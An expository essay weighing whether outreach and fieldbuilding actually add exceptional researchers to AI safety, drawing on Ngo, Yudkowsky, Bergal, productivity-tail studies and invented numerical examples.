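# Would exceptional researchers enter AI safety without outreach?

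## The question, and why the case for broad recruiting depends on it

AI safety is research and related work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Its technical core is alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Technical researchers also work on interpretability (studying a model's internals to work out what it is computing), evaluations that test models for dangerous abilities, and control (finding ways to use a model safely even if its aims turn out to be bad). The rest of the field works on policy, forecasting and advocacy.

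The field is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) counted staff organisation by organisation and estimated about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in everything else, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. If both parts kept growing at the rates that fit the earlier data, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest, the total in late 2026 would be around 1,400. These numbers are rough because the author guessed each organisation's size from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. The author also conceded that the method could miss many people who do safety work only some of the time. One reader noticed that the estimates for past years had risen with each revision and suggested that the current figure might be too low by 50 to 100%.

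Outreach is deliberate effort to bring people into this field. The organisations that do it usually call it fieldbuilding, a term that also takes in training and infrastructure. The best-known examples are these:

- Student groups, such as Harvard's AI Safety Student Team, introduce people to the subject at their universities.
- 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, publishes guides, a podcast and a job board, and talks to people one to one.
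- BlueDot Impact teaches courses on AI safety and helps its students find work in the field.
- MATS, a twelve-week research fellowship, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a survey of its alumni.
- LessWrong, a community blog that began in 2009, carries much of the field's informal research and argument.

LessWrong is the exception, since most people who post there are not trying to recruit anyone. In December 2026, for example, Garg posted *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, which tallies the research themes offered by four fellowships. People disagree about whether this kind of writing counts as outreach.

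Recruiting and training now run at a large scale relative to the field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide to careers in this work, reports an estimate by two fieldbuilding organisations, Kairos and Constellation, that around 2,000 AI safety research fellows will go through training in 2026. That is more than three times the technical staff in the 2025 headcount. MATS reports that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but this figure doesn't show where they would have gone without the fellowship.

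### The recruiting argument

The usual case for recruiting widely runs roughly like this:

1. Research impact is heavy-tailed, meaning that a few researchers account for a large share of the total.
2. Nobody can reliably pick out those few in advance.
3. So the field should recruit many people in order to catch the few.

The conclusion also requires that at least some of those few would have done something else if nobody had recruited them, a premise that people who make the argument often leave unsaid. If every exceptional researcher would have entered the field anyway, broad recruiting adds none of them. It might still be worth the money because of the other people it brings in, but then its defenders would have to justify it by what those people do.

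80,000 Hours acknowledges the dependence in a parenthesis, where it makes a fieldbuilder's impact depend on what the people helped would have done otherwise. Its main worked example shows how much rests on that. BlueDot has reached more than 7,000 people, of whom nearly 1,000 now have full-time AI safety roles. Suppose the courses made each of those 1,000 around 10% more likely to join the field. BlueDot would then be responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, a good return for a staff of seven. (Nearly 1,000 alumni would also be almost the entire field as the 2025 headcount drew it, so either the headcount missed a lot of people or the two sources mean different things by an AI safety role.)

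The 10% is an assumption, and it applies equally to everyone. If the distribution of useful work has a heavy tail, applying it equally matters more than the exact percentage. For example, if 990 of 1,000 entrants each do one unit of useful work and the other ten each do 100, the ten account for just over half of the 1,990 units. If outreach raised everyone's chance of joining by ten percentage points, it added 199 units in expectation. If it raised only the 990's chances because the ten would have joined anyway, it added 99. If each of the ten did 1,000 units instead, the first figure would rise to 1,099 and the second would still be 99. So a heavier tail makes broad recruiting look more valuable under the assumption that outreach affects everyone equally, but more of that apparent value disappears if the best people would have joined anyway.

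Outreach could even make the best people less likely to enter the field. 80,000 Hours warns that the most capable people in an audience may be easier to discourage, because they often have high standards and good alternatives. It thinks outreach has bad outcomes much less often than good ones, but acknowledges that people who never get involved are hard to survey.

### How heavy the tail is, and how much of it anyone can predict

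How much people differ in what they achieve is partly an empirical question. Max Daniel and Benjamin Todd reviewed the research on it in 2021 in *How much does performance differ between people?* Daniel did most of the work at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Todd wrote for 80,000 Hours. They advise against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property and prefer to ask what share of the total the top 1% hold. Their figures include the following.

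| Measure | Share of the top 10% | Share of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Output in simple jobs such as mail carrier | 27% | 3.0% |
| Papers over a scientist's career | 24% | 4.0% |
| Citations over a scientist's career | 34% | 7.2% |
| Weeks on the New York Times fiction bestseller list, among authors with at least six | 68% | 46% |
| Founders' equity in start-ups from the Y Combinator programme | not given | over 80% |

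On these measures, science is much closer to mail delivery than to start-ups. A scientist at the 99th percentile for citations gets about 7.5 times as many as the median scientist, and one at the 99.99th percentile gets about 25 times as many. Those differences are large, but smaller than people imply when they describe some researchers as worth hundreds of their colleagues. The size of the differences also depends on which scientists are counted. The citation figures come from a model fitted to physicists with long publishing careers, which leaves out everyone who dropped out early. Daniel and Todd also found that tails tend to be heavier in more select groups. Among scientists with roughly above-average citations for papers in *Nature*, the top 1% have 26% of those citations, after dividing the credit among co-authors.

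All of these figures describe skew in people's actual performance, but a recruiter has to act before that performance is known. Recruiting therefore depends on how unequal people's *expected* performance is, given what anyone can know about them at the time. Expected and actual inequality can differ completely. Todd's summary of the review, 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), gives the example of a lottery, where the winnings are extremely unequal although every ticket had the same chance.

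Daniel and Todd found more direct evidence on this point for science than for any other field, mainly in a 2016 paper in *Science* by Sinatra and colleagues. The paper models the citations to a single article as Q × p, where Q is the scientist's ability factor, fixed for a whole career, and p is luck, drawn afresh for each article. A scientist's total citations over N articles are therefore Q times the sum of N draws of luck. Luck dominates for any one article, but over a long career it largely averages out, and most of the difference between scientists' totals comes from Q. Sinatra and colleagues also tested a simpler model in which scientists do not differ in ability, and the data ruled it out.

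That supports the idea that some researchers are better in a lasting way, but it also shows that the lasting part, Q, can look modest by itself. The top 1% of scientists hold only 3.1% of total Q, about the same concentration as output among mail carriers. The people with very large totals have a high Q, write a great deal and also get lucky.

A recruiter of students cannot see Q either. Daniel and Todd say it can be estimated from the citation records of scientists at least about fifteen years into their careers, and students have no such record. They do cite one signal from school age, the score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which is marked out of 42. Each additional point is associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations later on. If the effect compounds, a lead of ten points predicts about 55% more citations. That is useful information about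 a teenager, but it falls well short of identifying the one person in a hundred whom the recruiting argument is about.

Daniel and Todd's best guess is that predicted performance is moderately to extremely heavy-tailed in complex work whose results can scale, but they call this debatable and finished the project a little less confident of it than when they started. Readers of the review objected that citations are a winner-takes-most market. Researchers often cite the same paper even when it is barely better than the next one, so a thousand extra citations need not mean a thousand times more knowledge. Daniel replied that altruists should generally care about outcomes, whatever produces them. That is fair for outcomes valued in themselves, but citations are only a proxy, and nobody has a measure of how much each researcher has reduced AI risk. None of the review's datasets covers AI safety,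 so Premise 1 is an extrapolation from other sciences. It is reasonable as long as nobody attaches a precise multiple to it.

How well we can predict who will produce great results also affects what kind of outreach makes sense, and whether the hidden premise matters. If chance alone decided who produced them, every additional entrant would be equally likely to do so. There would be no exceptional people, so the objection that the best come anyway would have no force. If ability were instead plain to see by the age of twenty, a field could write to fifty people and would have no reason to recruit thousands. Daniel and Todd make a similar point when they say that being able to identify such people ahead of time would favour a more targeted approach.

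The disagreement matters most between those extremes, where people differ in lasting ways that outsiders can only partly see. Judging by the evidence from science, research falls roughly there. In that middle range, the traits that make someone exceptional, such as curiosity or a habit of reading far outside a syllabus, might plausibly also lead them to the field without help.

### Three meanings of "without outreach"

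When people say that someone would have entered AI safety anyway, they are comparing the actual world with an imagined one in which something is missing. People who argue about outreach differ in what they imagine is missing.

The smallest change to consider is removing a single programme. MATS plans to run a cohort from January to April 2027, mostly in Berkeley and London. If it cancelled, the people it would have taken could still apply to other fellowships, take a BlueDot course, write to a researcher directly or apply for a job. A very strong candidate would probably get in by one of these routes, perhaps some months later. This is the relevant comparison for a funder with one more grant to make. Even if removing one programme makes little difference, outreach as a whole could still have a large effect, because the remaining programmes partly make up for the missing one.

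A larger change would remove all organised recruiting, including student groups, courses, fellowships and career advisers, but leave the writings, research problems, grants and jobs in place. A student could still come across a paper or a LessWrong post and follow it up. 80,000 Hours makes roughly this comparison when it discusses the field's growth from a few dozen full-time people in 2017 to over a thousand in 2025. It credits some of the growth to the surge of interest in AI after large language models appeared, but judges that the field would not have grown nearly as much without active fieldbuilding. Even if that is true of the field's total growth, the ten best researchers might have entered without fieldbuilding.

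The broadest version of the question removes everything the field's founders wrote or built. There would be no Machine Intelligence Research Institute (founded in 2000), Future of Humanity Institute (2005) or LessWrong, and none of the posts or grants that grew out of them. Some capable people would surely have started worrying about advanced AI on their own as the systems improved. But they would have had no field to enter, and in this sense almost nobody in AI safety today entered it without help. This comparison is useful for judging the field's history but has little bearing on whether to pay for another course.

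Much of the apparent disagreement comes from switching between these comparisons, which is easiest to do when the influence is a piece of writing. 80,000 Hours lists podcasts, videos and *AI 2027*, a published scenario of rapid AI progress, among its examples of fieldbuilding. It also reports that over 60% of respondents to a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, cited a specific fieldbuilding project as a major influence. That figure may therefore include people who only read or listened to something. Someone who thinks of outreach as courses and campus groups would say those people entered the field without outreach.

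Imag, a hypothetical researcher found LessWrong at seventeen, read it for three years, never joined a student group, and then wrote to an alignment researcher and got a job. People who agree on all these facts could use them to show either that the best people find their own way or that the efforts of LessWrong's founders worked. But the case for broad recruiting is a case for funding programmes, so this career supports it only if some current or future programme would do for someone else what LessWrong did for this researcher.

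## The view that the best researchers come unaided

In *My 2025 donations (so far)*, Richard Ngo (2025) reviewed the roughly $460,000 he had given away that year and named two grants he would now handle differently. He had given $100,000 to Apart Research, which runs hackathons where people can try AI safety research, and would now give perhaps half that. He had also put about $25,000 towards a public debate in London on whether an intelligence explosion is plausible, and would no longer fund it, partly because he no longer considered public outreach a valuable strategy. Ngo is an independent researcher who used to work on OpenAI's governance team, according to the notes for his interview on the podcast Manifold.

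When a reader asked what had changed his mind, Ngo answered that he "used to not actually believe in heavy-tailed impact". He had put it down to luck that the early rationalists, who gathered around LessWrong, were more right than academics about AI progress, and that Peter Thiel and Elon Musk succeeded repeatedly. He now believes that people "can actually be good not just lucky". So he has lost interest in recruiting a lot of people "and hoping something good comes out of it", and tries to aim outreach at the very best people instead.

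He added that the field's best thinkers are still, disproportionately, the ones who were there very early. In his view, people who need a softened message are "seldom going to be the ones who can think clearly about this stuff". He thinks the same of people who need to see others taking the subject seriously before they get involved. This matters to him because he thinks the field is badly short of high-quality thinking.

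People who argue for broad recruiting usually start from the same heavy tail, but they give the opposite advice because they assume nobody can pick out the best people early. Ngo's plan needs someone who can, and he doesn't think good judges are common. Elsewhere he writes that funders have trouble telling in advance who will do good research, and even afterwards which research was good. His solution is to rely on his own taste. He plans to hire research assistants, and if that goes well, it will take up most of his donation budget for the next year. Other funders can copy this only if they have someone whose taste they trust as much as Ngo trusts his.

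Ngo also doubts that winning over eminent people does much good. AI safety advocates convinced several of the most influential AI researchers that advanced AI is dangerous, but he thinks most of those researchers still can't reason clearly about it. He cites Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded, because Ngo finds it hard to imagine a coherent strategy behind the company. When Ngo gives a talk, he cares less about how much he changes the average listener's mind than about the largest change in any one listener. By that standard, a talk can succeed even if it puts off most of the audience, although he accepts that one of his own went too far.

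### The replies that agree with him

Ngo posted the same answer on LessWrong, where one reader went further. Among people who had not been in the field early, this reader picked out those whose work seemed most impressive and reported that "0 of them needed hand-holding or 'outreach'" to get involved. Another participant took Ngo's comment to assume that the very best people "will naturally run into" LessWrong and the idea of existential risk, so university organising and advertising add little "on the current margin". Someone in the thread also suggested that doing high-quality research is often the best outreach to such people.

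None of them counts writing as the kind of outreach they reject. The reader who counted zero called the Sequences, Eliezer Yudkowsky's long essay series that many early LessWrong members read, an amazing intervention that still has benefits. So they are imagining a world without organised recruiting, not claiming that anyone would have worked out the problem alone.

The same reader also ranked some community-building efforts by how well they had worked. The best local research groups affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) came first, followed by the workshops of the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), effective altruism conferences, and the introductory programmes that effective altruism groups run at universities. The reader thought that gatherings worked better the more they consisted of people trying to do the work rather than get others on board. As an exception,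 the reader named the parties that fans held to mark the end of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which were closer to outreach but seemed to have had a notable impact. The reader admitted to having seen only a selection of these activities.

Some people who hold this view think broad recruiting does harm besides costing money. The reader who made the ranking suspected that a smaller and more intense effective altruism movement would have done more good. Another participant guessed that the field now drowns out original thinkers, or uses money and social pressure to pull them towards mainstream views. Ngo lists the "takeover" of AI safety by effective altruism as one possible reason the field no longer seems to attract people who could have founded it. If that is right, outreach could add people to the field but lose it some of its best potential members. Nobody in the discussion named anyone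 the field had lost in this way, so this remains a guess.

### Yudkowsky on why money cannot buy the right people

MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of 43 points by Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, contains a harsher version of the argument. Most of the list explains why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. Near the end, he discusses the people working on the problem and says that he figured out its difficulties "using the null string as input". A null string is text with nothing in it, so he means that nobody prompted him. He finds it hard to hope for real alignment work from anyone who waited for someone else to give them a persuasive argument.

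He then considers the obvious shortcut of paying proven geniuses from other fields $5 million each to work on alignment. He expects this to fail for several reasons:

- These people proved themselves in fields where results quickly show who is right, and they might do worse without that feedback.
- They chose fields where others could easily see their talent, even if humanity needed it more somewhere else.
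- The ability to notice deadly problems unprompted is rare, so any given genius probably lacks it.
- Once hired, they would not know where the real difficulties are or be able to tell good work from bad, and neither would the people paying them.

Yudkowsky concedes that highly talented people are more likely than a random person to make a core contribution, especially if they are in their twenties, truly interested and have done the reading. He would have a little more hope in a credible promise to pay large sums to anyone who has produced good work, with separate funding up front for people who might. Nobody would have to identify the winner of such a prize beforehand, although somebody would still have to recognise good work.

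His test for a core alignment researcher is whether the person could have written the list from scratch. Reading it and agreeing does not count. He says he put off writing it for about five years because he had other things to do, and nobody else seems to have written it in that time. He also says he tried very hard to find or train a replacement for himself before his health got worse, and failed.

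A commenter on *agi ruin* at LessWrong sympathised with the complaint that nobody else was adding new items to the list. They praised *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an influential paper on how a trained AI system could end up pursuing goals of its own, but remembered it as "prompted". A test that counts only unprompted work as evidence of the rare ability has a problem, because no recruit could ever pass it, however good their work. The commenter also doubted that Yudkowsky himself had started without a prompt, because by his own account he at first wanted to hasten superhuman AI.

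Yudkowsky's account implies that many people who could do alignment research never entered the field. By his count, after 21 years, humanity has one person who can do what he does. He also imagines a world that handles the problem well, in which half the people who would have gone into string theory went into alignment instead "and made real progress there". He denies that persuasion or money would bring such people in and leave them able to do the work. This argument against broad recruiting differs from the claim that outreach is redundant because the best researchers come anyway. If he is right, the field is missing most of its best potential researchers and does not know how to get them.

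### Why ability and unaided entry might go together

This view rests on the claim that the traits that help someone excel at AI safety research also lead them to it without outreach. In a settled science, a student can do excellent work on problems that a supervisor chooses, and colleagues will agree on whether the answer is right. AI safety has had much less of that structure, so researchers have often had to notice a problem that others were ignoring, decide that it mattered, and keep at it without much approval. Curious people who read widely are more likely to come across the field's writings, independent thinkers are less likely to dismiss them for sounding strange, and people used to working without instructions are more likely to start before anyone offers them a place on a course.

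*Book Review*, a LessWrong review of the persuasion book *How Minds Change*, attributes that community's success to selection, because it drew in people with high intellectual curiosity who were willing to tolerate weird ideas. A participant in the discussion of Ngo's comment described the key trait as the ability to switch off "normalcy bias", the assumption that things will carry on as usual. In this person's experience, people who took future AI seriously also tended to take COVID seriously in February 2020. The same participant noted that some of these people may simply be pessimists. Someone who often predicts disasters that never happen would have been early on both AI and COVID without being an unusually good thinker.

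A commenter on *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* thought that barriers to entry might be useful because they filter for committed people, but partly retracted this because family obligations can stop even a very committed person. Any test that requires people to get through alone selects for ability and drive, but also for free time, savings, good English and a taste for the existing community's culture. One advocate of reaching a wider audience has observed that people who suit the rationalist community find it easily once they start searching online. This supports the view that people of that type will enter unaided, but it may not apply to a brilliant experimentalist who dislikes long blog posts.

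So the correlation is plausible, but even a strong one would not by itself make outreach redundant. Imagine 10,000 people with the technical skills to work on AI safety, of whom 100 would be exceptional at it. To enter unaided, they must find the field's writings, take them seriously and then act on them. Suppose an ordinary person in this group has a 20% chance of getting through each step, and an exceptional one has a 60% chance. The chance of getting through all three is then 0.8% (0.2³) for the ordinary person and 21.6% (0.6³) for the exceptional one.

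On these invented numbers, an exceptional person is 27 times as likely as the others to enter unaided. About 101 people would do so, about 22 of them exceptional, compared with one in a hundred in the original group. Anyone who met them would rightly conclude that unaided entrants are unusually able as a group. Yet 78 of the 100 exceptional people would still be doing something else. If outreach then brought in 1,000 of the remaining people at random, about eight of them would be exceptional. People who need outreach would indeed seldom be the best, since more than 99% of these recruits would not be exceptional, but outreach would still have increased the number of exceptional researchers by more than a third.

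For 90 of the 100 to arrive unaided, each would need about a 97% chance of getting through each step. Ngo's remark about softened messages doesn't depend on odds that high, because it is about how good the people who need persuading are, and it leaves open how many good people never hear the argument. But the participant who said that the very best will naturally run into these ideas is right only if the odds are close to that high.

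Vernor Vinge's career fits this stronger claim poorly. He was a computer science professor and novelist who published an essay in 1993 on how humanity might survive the arrival of superhuman intelligence, years before AI safety existed as a field. He seems to have noticed the problem without prompting, but as far as one early participant in the field knows, he never joined its mailing lists or had contact with anyone in it. The same participant read one of Vinge's novels as a college freshman in 1994 and began to worry about an AI takeover, but went into cryptography on the assumption that plenty of smarter people would be working on AI safety. Both had the curiosity and the independence, but the freshman also had a false belief about how many others were working on the problem, which a short conversation could have corrected.

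### Who counts as the best, and who was early

The evidence for this view consists mostly of its holders' impressions of people they admire. Ngo says that the people with whom he has the most insightful conversations tend to be the ones who were there from the beginning, and the reader who counted zero started from the people they most respect. But both learned what good thinking about AI looks like partly from the early writers, so they would be expected to rate those writers highly. Ngo recognises this problem, and offers as one possible explanation that the founders seem brilliant because they built the framework everyone else now works in, and so use it better than anyone. He has also noticed that a striking share of the people he finds most thoughtful about politics have ties to a single small organisation, Leverage, and wonders whether this reflects his own tastes and contacts. Someone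 who thinks the early rationalists were overconfident, as at least one critic in the thread does, would list different people and might find a different pattern.

Early arrivals had other advantages too. Ngo sorts the field into four waves:

| Wave | When they came, roughly |
|---|---|
| Founders | Set up the first institutions and ideas before 2015 |
| Old guard | Joined or supported the founders before 2015 |
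| Safety scalers | 2015 to 2020 |
| Newcomers | Since 2020 |

Ngo warns that the scheme rests on fuzzy intuitions, gossip and other unreliable sources. If it is accurate, the first two waves had at least a decade to develop their ideas, at a time when they had few rivals and there were many basic points that nobody had yet made. He suggests that they also benefited from the early years of blogging, which brought people and ideas together in a way that is hard to repeat.

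Ngo says effective altruism began seriously pushing people towards AI safety only around 2014 or 2015. There was so little organised recruiting before then that earlier arrivals could hardly have come through it, whatever they were like. Comparing early and late arrivals therefore can't separate the effect of coming unaided from the effect of coming early. A fair test would compare people who entered in the same year, some through a programme and some not. The reader who counted zero gets closer to this by leaving out the early arrivals, so that reply is better evidence than Ngo's observation. But it is still one person's impression of an unstated number of people, and it depends on knowing what each of them "needed", which even they might not know.

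### Ngo's own entry, and the outreach he still wants

Ngo's own history fits his rule poorly. He says he needed a lot of social proof before he got involved in AI safety, and he places himself among the safety scalers, the wave that joined as the field was becoming more professional. A recruiter who followed his present advice would probably have passed over the younger Ngo. He explains his own case by saying he "got lucky" in being exposed to enough world-class people, for example by talking to OpenAI's co-founders and watching its board crisis from close up. He doubts that others can repeat the experience, though he uses his blog to try to pass on what he learned.

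This explanation weakens the rule more than a lone exception would. If contact with excellent people improved Ngo's thinking after he joined, then people learn to think clearly partly by being in the field. Someone who needs social proof at 22 could be thinking well at 30. A recruiter who treats the need for reassurance as a sign of fixed limits would miss such people, and nobody knows how many there are. Ngo could reply that they are too few to justify large programmes. He may be right, but his own case isn't evidence that they are rare.

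Ngo still wants some outreach, targeted "precisely to the very best people", which would be pointless if all of them were coming anyway. Tristan W, the reader who had asked about his change of mind, asked whether Ngo expected the most talented people to enter the field unaided. Tristan W also asked what the policy would mean in practice. Fellowships might already be selective enough, since they have become very competitive. Or the field might do better to approach people who have already succeeded in related areas, for instance at an exclusive event alongside NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference.

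Yudkowsky's own institute, MIRI, has recruited selectively. Eli Tyre, who worked on the AI Risk for Computer Scientists (AIRCS) workshops, says they were "explicitly recruitment programs for MIRI". He believes that all or most of the participants did a technical interview before MIRI invited them. Over several days, staff and participants assessed each other and had personal conversations of a kind rare in job interviews. The workshops also introduced people, to some extent, to the culture of MIRI and the rationalists. People who could pass a technical interview were strong candidates by ordinary standards, but MIRI still thought it worth inviting them and spending days with them before deciding whom to hire.

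## The view that outreach changes what even the best people do

MIRI spent several days with each group of promising candidates. In *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026), Asya Bergal argues that much simpler efforts also reliably change careers. Bergal makes grants at Coefficient Giving, on a team of 11 that gave over $150 million in 2025 to MATS, BlueDot, 80,000 Hours, university groups and others. By "capacity-building" she means increasing the amount of talent working to prevent global catastrophes. She includes books, blogs and videos as well as courses and events, so her term is broader than the organised recruiting that Ngo's supporters reject.

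### The multiplier argument

Bergal starts from an argument that fieldbuilders call the multiplier effect. Someone with a little spare time can use it to do AI safety research, or to persuade an equally talented friend to work on AI safety for life. Persuading the friend nearly doubles the person's lifetime impact, because it adds a whole career and takes little time. Bergal says the argument depends on how good the person's own research would have been and how easy it is to persuade people of similar talent.

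As an invented example, suppose a month of the recruiter's own work is worth one unit, and the friend has 30 years of equally good work ahead, or 360 units. A month of persuasion is then worthwhile if it raises the friend's chance of entering the field by more than one in 360, or about 0.3 percentage points. Even weak persuasion would do that. But if the recruiter's work is worth 100 times the friend's, the month has to raise that chance by about 28 points. And if the friend is exceptional but certain to join anyway, the month of persuasion achieves nothing.

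Bergal says she has only intuitions about the value of the research given up. She thinks many of the people whom large safety organisations are now hiring could found outreach organisations or join them early, and would have more impact that way. In 2021 she divided her own time between grants for technical research and grants for capacity-building, then switched entirely to capacity-building because she thought that team had several times the impact, perhaps ten times. She adds that the opportunities in technical grantmaking look significantly better now than they did then.

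She has more evidence on persuasion, from her team's surveys of people in the field and from many conversations. She concludes that "easy-to-execute interventions" reliably change careers, including those of people who go on to do highly impactful work. If that is true of the very best among them, Ngo's supporters are wrong.

In her account, outreach can change what the best people do even if they already know about the field. In her experience, a piece of writing usually reaches few people, though there are rare large successes, while a programme or event can have a sizeable effect without being especially good. Programmes and events let newcomers talk to people who already do the work, ideally one to one. She speculates that meeting others at a similar stage also leads people who had followed the subject online in a detached way to seriously consider changing careers.

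So Bergal could accept that the best people will run into LessWrong and still think they need outreach. In the earlier example, each of 100 exceptional people had a 60% chance of getting through each of three steps. If a workshop gave them no new information but raised their chance of getting through the last step, acting on the ideas, to 90%, about 32 of them would enter instead of 22.

Acting on the ideas behind AI safety may be especially hard for the most capable people, because they have the most to give up. 80,000 Hours points out that AI companies can pay staff millions of dollars to speed up progress, which AI safety can't match. It concludes that the field has to compete for top performers by having excellent fieldbuilders make compelling arguments. It also reports that the best candidate for a safety job is often much better than the second best, so one more strong applicant can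 make a big difference.

### Support from researchers, and a remark about timing

Bergal asked four people who don't work on capacity-building for their views. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the research organisation Redwood Research, agreed that the field underrates capacity-building and does too little of it. He emphasised researchers doing it themselves more than she did, because he thinks research and capacity-building complement each other. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, said that getting people to think through the issues around transformative AI had gone "quite well historically" and had probably left the field in a much better position. He sees MATS and Redwood as two approaches to getting more technical research done, and thinks MATS looks at least competitive. He was less sure about Bergal's advice to new hires, since he doesn't know how many of them could start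 an organisation.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt's support for outreach carries some weight because they run a research organisation that would lose staff time if people took the advice. But they were judging outreach as a whole. Shlegeris praised MATS for helping to produce a huge amount of research, which it could have done with typical entrants alone. Neither he nor Greenblatt said that the best researchers would have stayed away without it.

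The other two, Trevor Levin and Julian Hazell, are Bergal's colleagues at Coefficient Giving, where they work on AI governance and policy. Levin said that many projects lack a founder or would have much more impact with a couple of great hires. Hazell credited a career development grant from Coefficient Giving and a fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, with making him a useful contributor much faster. But he thought he "probably would've eventually found my way into AI governance work regardless".

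Hazell's remark partly supports both sides, and how much it supports each depends on the time available. Suppose an exceptional researcher would enter the field unaided in three years, and a fellowship brings them in now. The three extra years are a tenth of their career if useful work will be possible for another 30 years, but they double the time the researcher has to contribute if the decisive period lasts only six. Bergal says many people, including some university students, do useful work within a year of getting involved, so outreach can be worthwhile even if time is short.

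One reader of her post expected AI to overtake the top human experts in 2028. They guessed that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research, so they would spend less on beginners. If that forecast is right, a researcher who arrives three years late would contribute little or nothing, and the objection that outreach only recruits people who would have come anyway is much weaker.

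### What Ngo's critics replied

Ngo's comment about heavy tails also drew several objections. Some readers defended outreach to voters and politicians, but one participant pointed out that Ngo was talking about recruiting researchers. The other objections concern researchers, though not all concern exceptional ones.

One reader agreed with Ngo that a few people produce most of the progress on hard problems and that nobody should water down the message. But the reader wanted the main ideas to circulate widely, because picking out the best people is "expensive and error-prone" and even "pretty great people" might otherwise never hear of the problem. The reader added that spreading ideas can take relatively few resources. This objection applies directly to Ngo's plan to aim only at exceptional people. A critic of the field's search for "geniuses" gives some reasons why a judge might miss one.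 In conversation, nerves or an unfamiliar way of communicating can look like a lack of ability, and people more readily describe men than women as brilliant.

The reader who wanted wide circulation also told a story that partly supports Ngo. In 2022 and 2023 they held about eight retreats at their house for around 60 people. They got a decent idea of how well at least half of the guests understood alignment, and only two of those had a good grasp of the core concepts. The reader thought BlueDot's courses were giving many people a watered-down version of the subject, and urged Ngo to advise BlueDot on what to teach. Better teaching might have raised the number who understood, so it doesn't show how many guests could have become excellent, but it does suggest that bringing people in is not enough. Another participant said they would be far more excited by a newcomer persuaded by Rob Miles's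 videos on AI safety than by one who came through a video from 80,000 Hours.

The same host said that highly competent people who lack confidence often meet others who have been misinformed about AI risk, and come away doubting their own sound views. In the discussion of Bergal's post, someone else said that very talented people often refuse to go into AI safety because of impostor syndrome. They said that Kairos, which supports university groups, tries to word its decisions so that applicants don't read too much into a rejection. People in the field may make the problem worse. One person said that, of all the communities they had been in, AI safety and effective altruism circles were the most explicit in telling people they might not be smart enough.

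This may well apply to exceptional people, who can also lack confidence. A clear thinker might reasonably hesitate to give up a good career for a small field that most experts ignore, and might want to see that other sensible people have done it, so the need for social proof may not be the bad sign Ngo takes it to be. The field could lose exceptional researchers who lack confidence, but nobody has counted how many able people leave for that reason, so we don't know whether it has lost many.

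### One college and a dozen careers

Another reader answered Ngo with an example from their own university. About a dozen people who attended their college between 2017 and 2020 now work full time in AI safety, far more than from the university's other colleges. The reader took this as a sign of "social contagion", in which people take up an idea because those around them have, and as some evidence that the early entrants were lucky rather than good. They wondered whether people who arrived between 2012 and 2016 had depended less on social contagion.

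A dozen people from one college over roughly four years would be about 1% of the field as the 2025 headcount defined it. If the university's colleges admit students of similar ability, ability can't explain the difference between them, and the other colleges probably had students who would have entered AI safety if they had been around different people. But the college might have admitted more mathematicians, for instance. The cluster could also be due to chance, since any field will have clusters somewhere, and people are more likely to report a striking one than a college from which nobody came.

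The reader did not claim that any of the dozen were "particularly 'great'", so the cluster is evidence about typical entrants. Someone who thinks the best researchers enter the field unaided could accept this evidence and still think that an exceptional student at a neighbouring college would have found the field alone. Testing that would require knowing whether the exceptional people in the field cluster as much as everyone else does. Contagion by itself also doesn't make a case for funding programmes, because friends can persuade each other without a grant, although a student group could give them a reason to meet.

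### Talented people with conventional tastes

The most direct objection to Ngo's view concerns who finds the field attractive. One participant argued that skilled mathematicians and AI researchers could be very good at alignment, at least in areas such as interpretability, without wanting to do socially unconventional work. If skill and that desire are largely independent, the talented people who enter without outreach are those who also have unusual tastes, and the field misses most of the rest. A contributor to *Does EA get the best people?* had a similar worry about the rationalist community and parts of effective altruism. They thought that having many "mentally weird" members helped these communities understand big problems, but doubted that the communities could attract the people who are best in the world at reasoning rigorously or behaving ethically.

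Whether outreach changes what exceptional people do depends on the work. A brilliant experimentalist might make great progress on a well-specified interpretability problem without ever having wondered whether AI could end the world. An invitation from a respected colleague could draw such a person into the field, as a taste for strange ideas draws others. Yudkowsky would reply that anyone who needs the invitation lacks the ability that matters most. Both views could be right about different parts of the field, in which case outreach to conventional mathematicians would bring in excellent researchers for some problems and very few for others.

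Another critic rejected the idea that a small, highly selected group matters most. They thought a larger group doing more ordinary and easily checked research might help more, even at lower quality. That research could make the next AI systems safe enough to use, and those systems could then do the harder conceptual research that only a few people can do today. This argument would support broad recruiting even if every exceptional researcher entered the field without outreach, because it denies that the field depends on them.

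People who think the field's main shortage is outside research can make the same argument. In the discussion of Bergal's post, one participant said that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research and most of it through helping others understand the situation. As an example of the shortage, 80,000 Hours says that one round of a policy fellowship at IAPS, an AI policy institute, drew thousands of applications, while a job helping to run the fellowship drew only a few qualified people.

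### Funders and programmes as judges of their own work

Sceptics reply that most of the evidence for outreach comes from people who fund it or carry it out. Bergal is writing about her own team's grants. 80,000 Hours, which reaches similar conclusions, does outreach itself and is one of her team's largest grantees. It also thanks her for feedback on drafts of its article. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent observers. Bergal acknowledges that her team found survey respondents partly through organisations that do capacity-building, that the funder's name on the survey may have prompted people to mention its grantees, and that she partly cherry-picked the personal accounts she published.

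*Do AI safety talent programmes work?* covers 17 programmes and finds that none has published a comparison group of any kind, such as a follow-up of rejected applicants. Those that discuss what would have happened without them rely on asking participants. Funders have put at least $70 million into such programmes. The article also says that Kairos raised $50 million based on what it called a "shallow retrospective" of around 80 people. It treats these shortcomings as understandable, since the programmes are small and fast-moving and the people who run them usually have no training in evaluation.

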